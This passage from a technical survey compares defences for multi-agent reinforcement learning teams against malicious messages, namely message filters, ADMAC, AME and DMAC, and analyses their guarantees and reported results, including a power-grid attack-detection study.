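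Progress can be slow even in a finite game. In *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove that for any rule that chooses the mixture from the payoff table alone, as R-MACRL does, and any number $N$, there is a game with $N$ strategies per player in which the method either fails to reach an equilibrium or has to add all $N$ strategies first. Some of these games have an equilibrium that uses only three strategies, and a rule with access to the full game's payoffs could reach an equilibrium in five iterations. Nobody has those payoffs in a task like Predator Prey, but Zhang and colleagues propose a partial substitute. Their method trains several candidate policies at each iteration, estimates how exploitable the population would be with each one, and adds the one with the lowest estimate.

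Stopping early is also risky because a player's worst-case loss can grow from one iteration to the next. *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three strategies. Both players start with the first strategy, against which an opponent can gain 1 by playing the second. Double oracle adds the second strategy for both players, and the new equilibrium uses only that strategy. But an opponent who plays the third strategy gains 2 against it, so the player is more exploitable than at the start. Playing the first strategy two-thirds of the time and the second one-third would have limited the opponent's gain to 2/3.

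McAleer and colleagues therefore choose the mixture that does best against every possible opponent, not only those in the table. In the exact version of their algorithm, the worst-case result never declines. The version with reinforcement learning lacks this guarantee but usually behaved the same way in their experiments. This property would suit a message filter, since a team with a limited training budget will almost always stop before convergence.

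A true equilibrium of the full game would guarantee a minimum expected team return, even against an attacker with a different aim. For example, an attacker who wants to lead the Roaches to a particular place might succeed, but could not push the expected return below that minimum. R-MACRL's trained mixture does not have this guarantee. Proving a limit on the damage requires assumptions about which messages an attacker can corrupt, and a defence designed around those assumptions.

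### A power-grid detector trained alongside its attacker

In *Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Proactive False Data Injection Detection*, Chen, Nguyen and Hassanaly (2024) trained an attacker and a detector at the same time, without keeping populations of earlier policies. They simulated a power grid with ten nodes, each with a smart inverter that helps stabilise the grid's frequency. The attacker can change the control setting of one inverter at a time. It receives a reward for disturbing the frequency and a penalty when the detector catches it.

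The detector compares the state of the grid with a prediction based on the grid's recent states. Every six time steps, it identifies which of the ten nodes is under attack or reports that none is. It receives a reward for a correct answer and an equal penalty for a wrong one. The attacker and the detector both learn through PPO. Chen and colleagues compared this detector with one trained offline on synthetic attacks at random times. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in five training runs.

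| Attackers and detector | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set of attackers: detector trained with them | 63 | 65 | 71 | 71 | 77 |
| First set of attackers: offline detector | 58 | 60 | 36 | 61 | 43 |
| Second set of attackers: detector with a head start | 33 | 39 | 39 | 42 | 46 |
| Second set of attackers: offline detector | 22 | 20 | 12 | 19 | 33 |

Against the first set of attackers, the detector trained with them outperformed the offline detector in every run, though by only 5 points in two runs. This comparison favours the detector trained with these attackers, because the offline detector had no previous exposure to them. Testing against R-MACRL's own attackers would favour R-MACRL in the same way.

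The detectors' ranking reversed when Chen and colleagues tested a simple attack that holds one inverter at its most disruptive setting for the whole episode. The offline detector was better at every node except node 6, which the learned attacker had often targeted. Training against the learned attacker had prepared the other detector for varied and fast-changing attacks, but that attacker had not explored this obvious one.

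To combine the strengths of both, Chen and colleagues initialised a detector with the offline detector's network, then trained it against a new attacker. It matched or exceeded the offline detector on the constant attacks and beat it against the attackers the new detector had trained with. Its accuracy against these attackers was 33 to 46 percent, much lower than the 63 to 77 percent of the detector trained without this initialisation, but the total disturbance to the grid averaged 20 on Chen and colleagues' scale, compared with 43 before. The stronger detector had pushed the attackers towards attacks that were harder to detect but less harmful. When the attacker adapts, a defence can therefore improve even if its detection accuracy falls.

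A detector that trains only against the latest attacker can also forget earlier ones. *Continual Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (CARL) of False Data Injection detection* (2024) addresses this with continual learning, in which a model learns a sequence of tasks, by treating each new attacker as a new task. R-MACRL keeps its old attackers instead, but this helps only with attacks found during training. The head start in the power-grid study suggests an easy addition. Before the first iteration, the designers could put simple handmade attacks into the population, such as flipped signs, zeros or honest messages replayed at the wrong time, so that the filters would train against them from the start.

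## Discounting or outvoting suspect messages

A team can also defend itself without reconstructing suspect messages. Receivers can give a suspect message less weight, follow the majority of their messages, or train under attack until they depend less on any one sender. Cutting a flagged agent's links, as Murimi tried with traffic lights, is an extreme form of the first option. These methods can't restore information that an attacker has destroyed, but they avoid the risk of acting on a faulty reconstruction.

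### Giving suspect messages less weight

In most communicative teams, a network mixes all incoming messages with the receiver's own observation, so it is hard to separate out the influence of a single message. Yu and colleagues designed ADMAC (Active Defense Multi-Agent Communication) to keep these influences apart. Each message contributes only a list of preferences, with one number per action, and the agent adds up the lists:

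$$v_i = f_B(h_i) + \sum_{j\neq i} w_i(m_j)\, f_M(o_i, m_j), \qquad p_i(a) = \frac{e^{v_i(a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{v_i(b)}}$$

The first term, $f_B(h_i)$, is the agent's own list, which it computes from its memory $h_i$. The function $f_M$ turns each message $m_j$ and the current observation $o_i$ into another list. A classifier computes the reliability weight $w_i(m_j)$, a number between 0 and 1, from the agent's memory, its observation and the message. The second formula converts the totals into a probability for each action.

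Suppose an agent has two actions and its own preferences are (0.5, 0). An honest message adds (1, 0) and a malicious one adds (0, 3). If both messages have a weight of 1, the totals are (1.5, 3), and the agent chooses the first action with a probability of 18 percent. If the classifier cuts the malicious message's weight to 0.1, the totals are (1.5, 0.3) and the probability rises to 77 percent. Removing the malicious message entirely would raise it to 82 percent. But if the classifier cut both messages' weights to 0.1, the probability would be 57 percent.

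Yu and colleagues prove that raising a message's weight always makes the action it favours most more likely. Let $u$ be the total preferences without the message, $b$ the message's list and $a$ the action with the highest number in $b$. Then

$$\frac{1}{p(a)} = \sum_c e^{u(c)-u(a)}\, e^{w\,(b(c)-b(a))}.$$

No difference $b(c)-b(a)$ is positive, so the sum falls and $p(a)$ rises as $w$ grows. This proves that the weight works as intended, but not that it limits the damage. If the malicious message in the example added (0, 30), a weight of 0.1 would reduce that to (0, 3), and the probability of the first action would again be 18 percent. The entries of a message lie between −1 and 1, which restricts the attacker somewhat, but ADMAC sets no explicit limit on the preferences that a message can produce.

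Because an agent computes each list from a single message, it can't use one message to interpret another. Keeping the messages apart also means that its memory records only observations. A lie can't stay in memory and distort later decisions, but the agent doesn't remember true messages either, so a sender may have to keep repeating where the target is.

### What counts as a reliable message

The classifier learns from labels that depend on a message's effect. Yu and colleagues define the best action as the one the trained agent would most probably choose if nobody had altered any messages. They label a message reliable if its number for the best action is above the average of its list. In the example, the first action is best. The honest list averages 0.5 and has a 1 for this action, so the message is reliable. The malicious list averages 1.5 and has a 0 for it, so the message is unreliable.

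This rule can mislabel messages when there are more than two actions. Suppose the preferences without a certain message are (1.5, 0, 0), which gives the first action a probability of 69 percent. The message adds (1, 3, −4). These values average 0, so the message counts as reliable, although it favours the second action more strongly than the first. With a weight of 1, it lowers the first action's probability to 38 percent and makes the second action the most likely.

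To find the best action, the training program needs the unaltered messages. Yu and colleagues used about 300,000 labelled examples.

### Tests of ADMAC

Yu and colleagues tested ADMAC on three tasks with five agents each. In Food Collector, agents search for items that match their own identity and broadcast the coordinates of any item meant for a teammate. In Predator Prey, all five must reach a fixed prey on a 10-by-10 grid, and each sees only the cells next to it. In Treasure Hunt, each agent knows where its own treasure is, but only a teammate can collect it. The score is the number of steps the team needs, so lower is better.

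In each test, the attacker altered each message with a certain probability. Of the four attacks, one added random noise, another chose the most harmful of ten random messages, and two used the gradient of the receivers' decisions, one in a single step and the other in five. ADMAC had better overall results than AME, adversarial training and undefended TarMAC.

Yu and colleagues compared several versions of ADMAC, with the probability of alteration set to 0.3, to find out which part mattered. Adding up preferences without the classifier didn't harm the team and sometimes made it slightly more robust. The classifier provided much more protection, especially against the attacks that searched for harmful messages. An ideal classifier, which always assigned the correct label, worked best, and the gap between it and the real one shows how much the results could improve with better classification.

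Each of the four attacks either optimizes for immediate harm or only adds noise. Unlike Xue and colleagues' attacker, none learns to mislead the team over a whole episode. An attacker trained against ADMAC could look for messages that the classifier rates as reliable, so the results are weak evidence of how well ADMAC would withstand an adaptive attacker.

The classifier's main weakness, which Yu and colleagues acknowledge, is judging messages about things only the sender knows. In their example, an agent can safely distrust a report of a target at coordinates (1, 1) because it has already searched there and found nothing. A Roach that hears from the Overseer about a distant part of the map has no such evidence.

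### Acting on small subsets of messages

In Sun and colleagues' Ablated Message Ensemble (AME), an agent makes many provisional decisions, each based on a small subset of its messages, and then combines them, so it doesn't have to judge individual messages.

The agent trains without attackers, receiving a random subset of $k$ messages at each step and learning to act on those alone. After deployment, it runs the same policy once for every possible subset of $k$ messages. If the agent has a fixed set of actions, it takes the one the policy chooses most often. If its actions are continuous, such as an acceleration, it takes the median of the policy's outputs in each dimension.

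A malicious message can directly affect only the subsets that contain it. In a team of $N$ agents, each agent receives $N-1$ messages. If $C$ of these are malicious, the number of clean subsets is $\binom{N-1-C}{k}$ out of $\binom{N-1}{k}$. For continuous actions, the guarantee requires that more than half are clean:

$$\binom{N-1-C}{k} > \frac{1}{2}\binom{N-1}{k}$$

The table shows how this works for nine agents and two malicious messages. Its last column gives the share of subsets that include a given sender.

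| Messages per subset | Clean subsets | All subsets | Share clean | Share with a given sender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 8 | 75% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 15 | 28 | 54% | 25% |
| 3 | 20 | 56 | 36% | 37.5% |
| 4 | 15 | 70 | 21% | 50% |

Subsets of two meet the condition, but not subsets of three. Subsets of one always meet it if fewer than half of the messages are malicious. *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Multi-Agent Communication* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2023), the version presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, keeps this limit on the number of malicious messages.

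### What the guarantee covers

With 15 clean subsets out of 28, the median can't be higher than the highest clean suggestion or lower than the lowest, even if the attacker sends extreme values. If the clean subsets suggest speeds between 40 and 50 miles per hour, the agent will drive at a speed in that range. This is usually safe, but if half of the clean subsets suggest passing an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the median could steer the agent straight into it.

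For a fixed set of actions, the condition depends on how many votes the winning action gets. The two malicious messages can affect 13 of the 28 subsets, so the winning action needs at least 14 votes to guarantee that one came from a clean subset. If the agent knows the maximum number of malicious messages, it can check the condition at every step by counting the votes.

If all 15 clean subsets vote to go north, north wins even if the attacker gets the other 13 to vote south. If only 12 clean subsets vote north and the other 3 vote west, south wins by 13 to 12, but 13 votes are too few for the guarantee. If 10 clean subsets vote north and 5 vote west, the attacker can get the other 13 to vote west as well. West then wins with 18 votes, which is enough for the guarantee, although most clean subsets voted north. The guarantee therefore rules out actions that no clean subset votes for, but the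 attacker can still choose among actions that only a minority of clean subsets vote for.

Sun and colleagues extend both results to the agent's return. With a fixed set of actions, if the condition holds at every step, the return under attack is at least as high as the same policy would get without an attack if it always drew the least helpful subset of messages. If only a few senders have the useful information, those subsets might never include their messages, and the guaranteed return could be very low.

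For continuous actions, the bound on the loss is

$$\frac{\epsilon_R + \gamma V_{\max}\,\epsilon_P}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here $\epsilon_R$ is the largest difference in immediate reward between two actions in the clean range, $\epsilon_P$ is the largest total difference in the probabilities of the next state, and $V_{\max}$ is the largest absolute value that any policy can have in any state. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, $V_{\max}$ can be as high as 100. Even if $\epsilon_R$ and $\epsilon_P$ are both 0.01, the bound then allows a loss of $(0.01 + 0.99)/0.01 = 100$, the entire return, so this guarantee for a whole episode is much less informative than the guarantee for a single action.

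### Tests of AME

Sun and colleagues tested AME on two tasks. In the first, nine agents search for food of their own colour, and an agent that sees another's food reports its position. In the second, ten distributors have to match their stock to customers' demand, and they share the demand they have observed to help each other estimate the preferences of the whole customer base. The attacker targeted one agent at a time, and the score was that agent's reward.

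Some attackers followed simple rules, such as reporting the most popular product as the least popular. Others learned by PPO to minimise the victim's reward, which makes this a stricter test than Yu and colleagues' attacks on ADMAC. With subsets of two messages, AME's reward under one or two attackers was similar to its reward without an attack. With three attackers, only 10 of the 28 subsets in the food task contain no attacker's message, but AME still did better than undefended agents. Against the strongest learned attackers, undefended agents sometimes did worse than agents that received no messages.

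In another test, nine agents each saw small parts of a handwritten digit and exchanged learned messages to identify it. AME stayed accurate under learned attacks that greatly reduced the undefended team's precision. It also withstood random messages from six of the eight senders, far more than its guarantee covers.

Evaluating every subset takes little computation for a small team. In a team of ten, an agent using subsets of two evaluates its policy 36 times per decision. For larger teams, Sun and colleagues propose evaluating only a random sample of subsets, which makes the guarantee probabilistic. With nine agents, two attackers and a single random subset of two, the chance of acting on clean messages is 15/28, or 54 percent, at each step, and only 0.2 percent for ten steps in a row. Under attack in the food task, even agents using a single subset earned much more than undefended agents.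 Reading only two messages at a time apparently helps by itself, since an undefended agent reads both malicious messages at every step.

### The cost of consensus

AME works well if honest messages contain overlapping information. If only one sender has a piece of information, its message appears in $k/(N-1)$ of the subsets, which is 7 of 28 with nine agents and subsets of two. If the other 21 subsets all yield one other action, that action wins the vote.

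Larger subsets would give a single informed sender more influence, but they would do the same for a single malicious sender, because each appears in the same share of subsets. The condition for continuous actions requires this share to be below one half, so any subset size that keeps one malicious sender from controlling the median also keeps one informed sender from controlling it. With a fixed set of actions, the informed sender has a better chance of determining the result, because the uninformed subsets may split their votes among several actions.

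The evidence is mixed on how AME affects performance when there is no attack. In Yu and colleagues' tests, AME performed poorly without an attack, which they attribute to agents missing information that only one sender had. Ma and colleagues found that AME raised the win rate without an attack in all eight of their comparisons, by 0.2 to 2.1 percentage points. The difference may come from the tasks. In Treasure Hunt, for example, only one agent knows the position of each treasure, so no other agent can confirm its report.

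Yu and colleagues' attacks also often exceeded what AME can handle. In a team of five, each agent receives four messages, and AME's guarantee allows only one of them to be malicious. If the attacker alters each message with probability 0.3, two or more are malicious in about 35 percent of steps. To guarantee robustness against even one malicious message, AME would have to use subsets containing only one message.

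### Removing suspect messages before the vote

Sun and colleagues suggest removing malicious messages before the vote so that the agent can use larger subsets. To find them, the agent considers each message separately and computes the action it would take if that were its only message. It then compares this action with the median of all these actions:

$$\beta_j = \lVert a_j - \mathrm{median}(a_1, a_2, \dots)\rVert_1$$

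A message's action bias is the sum, over all dimensions, of the absolute differences between the movement it suggests and the median movement. If the median movement is (1, 0) and a message suggests (−1, 1), its action bias is 3. In a test with two malicious and six honest senders, the malicious ones had a larger average bias over twenty episodes. This suggests that the method can find a consistently malicious sender, but it doesn't show how often the method would be right about a single message.

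In a team of thirty with three malicious messages, the largest subset size that meets the condition is 5. If the agent correctly removes one malicious message, it can use subsets of 8. But if it removes an honest message by mistake and still uses subsets of 8, only about 35 percent of the subsets are clean, and the guarantee no longer holds. A cautious agent would keep the old subset size until it was confident that the removed message was malicious. Moving from subsets of 5 to subsets of 8 also increases the number of combinations from about 119,000 to 3.1 million, so the agent would have to sample them anyway.

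Action bias has the same weakness as voting. An honest sender that is the only agent aware of a danger will suggest a different action from everyone else, which makes its message look malicious. An attacker can avoid detection by suggesting actions close to the median, although this limits the immediate damage.

### Training the team under attack

Adversarial training prepares the agents for malicious messages. The usual method alternates between training an attacker against the team and training the team against that attacker. The agents learn from their rewards which messages to rely on, so they don't need labeled examples of malicious messages.

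Adversarial training has had mixed results. In their food task, Sun and colleagues alternately trained an agent and two attackers, but the agent was no more robust than without this training. They suspect that it couldn't adapt because the team was large, any sender could be malicious, and the messages could change completely. Yu and colleagues found that adversarial training helped against strong attacks but made the team slightly slower when there was no attack. Alternating training can also go in cycles, which R-MACRL's populations are meant to prevent.

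Ma and colleagues' method, DMAC, uses an attacker that blocks messages instead of falsifying them. They observed that learned communication tends to concentrate on a few connections. In teams using T2MAC, 30 percent of the connections carried nearly 70 percent of the communication, so an attacker could do great harm by disrupting just those.

DMAC's attacker decides at every step which connections to block. It controls one masking agent for each pair of agents, so a team of nine has 36. Each masking agent uses the observations of its pair and information about their neighbours. Blocking everything would lower the team's reward, but it wouldn't reveal which connections matter most. The attacker's reward is therefore

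$$\frac{1}{\sum_t \gamma^t\,(w_1 r_t + w_2 n_t) + \xi},$$

where $r_t$ is the team reward, $n_t$ is the number of blocked connections, $w_1$ and $w_2$ are weights, and $\xi$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Suppose both weights are 1, and ignore $\xi$ and the discounting. If the attacker blocks two connections and the team earns 8, the denominator is 10. Blocking seven connections and lowering the team's earnings to 4 raises the denominator to 11, so the attacker gets a smaller reward although it has done more damage.

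Ma and colleagues then retrain the team's communication policy against this attacker, which forces the agents to find other ways to share information. In StarCraft II with T2MAC, the frequency of the busiest connection fell from 47.3 to 42.5, while the frequency of the least used connection rose from 8.2 to 15.2. The team therefore spread its communication more evenly, with little change in the average frequency.

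This training protects agents because a false message from one sender matters less when they can get the information elsewhere, but it doesn't teach them to recognise lies. It can't help when no other agent has the information. If the attacker blocked the Overseer's messages, the Roaches could learn to search the map on their own, but they couldn't learn where the Reapers were.

### How the defences compare

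The table compares these methods with the message filter.

| Defence | Information kept from a suspect message | Labels needed in training | Malicious messages tolerated | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message filter | An estimate of the original | True labels and original messages | No fixed limit | None |
| ADMAC | Its preferences, with less weight | Whether each message favours the best action | No fixed limit | None on return |
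| AME | Only what the combined subsets support | None | Fewer than half of those received | On actions and return, under conditions |
| DMAC | The message itself, unchanged | None | No fixed limit | None |

The method has "no fixed limit" on attackers only in the sense that it doesn't depend on an honest majority; enough attackers might still defeat it. Sun and colleagues inaccurately describe the message filter as a defence against one adversarial message, since Xue and colleagues also tested it against two malicious agents in teams of four and, in an appendix, in teams of three. AME's guarantee covers neither case, because most messages a benign agent receives would be malicious.

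Designers can also add the filter to a trained team without changing the agents, a practical advantage that the table doesn't show. ADMAC requires agents that add up separate preferences, AME requires agents that have learned to act on small subsets, and DMAC retrains the communication policy. Once the team is deployed, however, DMAC needs the least computation because it adds none to each decision.

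Few experiments compare these methods directly. Yu and colleagues left the message filter out of their tests of ADMAC, as did Sun and colleagues in their tests of AME. *Towards High Semantic Fidelity* compares against AME but not the filter. Ma and colleagues tested AME, the filter and DMAC on the same teams. The table shows win rates in percent against an attacker that learned its messages through reinforcement learning.

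| Method and task | No defence | Message filter | AME | DMAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2MAC, StarCraft II | 27.8 | 33.2 | 37.6 | 60.4 |
| T2MAC, navigation | 30.1 | 39.8 | 42.4 | 62.7 |
| T2MAC, Traffic Junction | 45.8 | 47.4 | 50.8 | 70.4 |
| T2MAC, Predator Prey | 37.9 | 38.2 | 40.5 | 66.3 |
| I2C, StarCraft II | 22.4 | 29.6 | 33.9 | 58.3 |
| I2C, navigation | 24.3 | 30.1 | 38.1 | 59.9 |
| I2C, Traffic Junction | 37.7 | 40.2 | 43.6 | 67.3 |
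| I2C, Predator Prey | 32.5 | 35.9 | 37.2 | 62.5 |

AME did better than the filter in every case, by 1.3 to 8 points, and DMAC did better than AME by about 20 to 26 points. The ranking was the same against random messages. Without an attack, DMAC raised the original win rates by 2.1 to 5.7 points, though some of this gain may come from the additional training. In their summary, Ma and colleagues report that DMAC improved on the other defences by 47.9 to 81.9 percent, in relative terms, under learned attacks on T2MAC. The lower figure is too high, because the improvement over AME in Traffic Junction is only 39 percent.

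AME did surprisingly badly here, recovering 5 to 25 percent of the win rate lost to the attack. In Sun and colleagues' tests, it lost little reward as long as the attackers stayed within its limit. The attacks here may have corrupted more than half of the messages that some agents received. T2MAC and I2C could also be a poor match for AME because their agents choose whom to communicate with, and an agent that receives only one or two messages can't outvote a malicious one.
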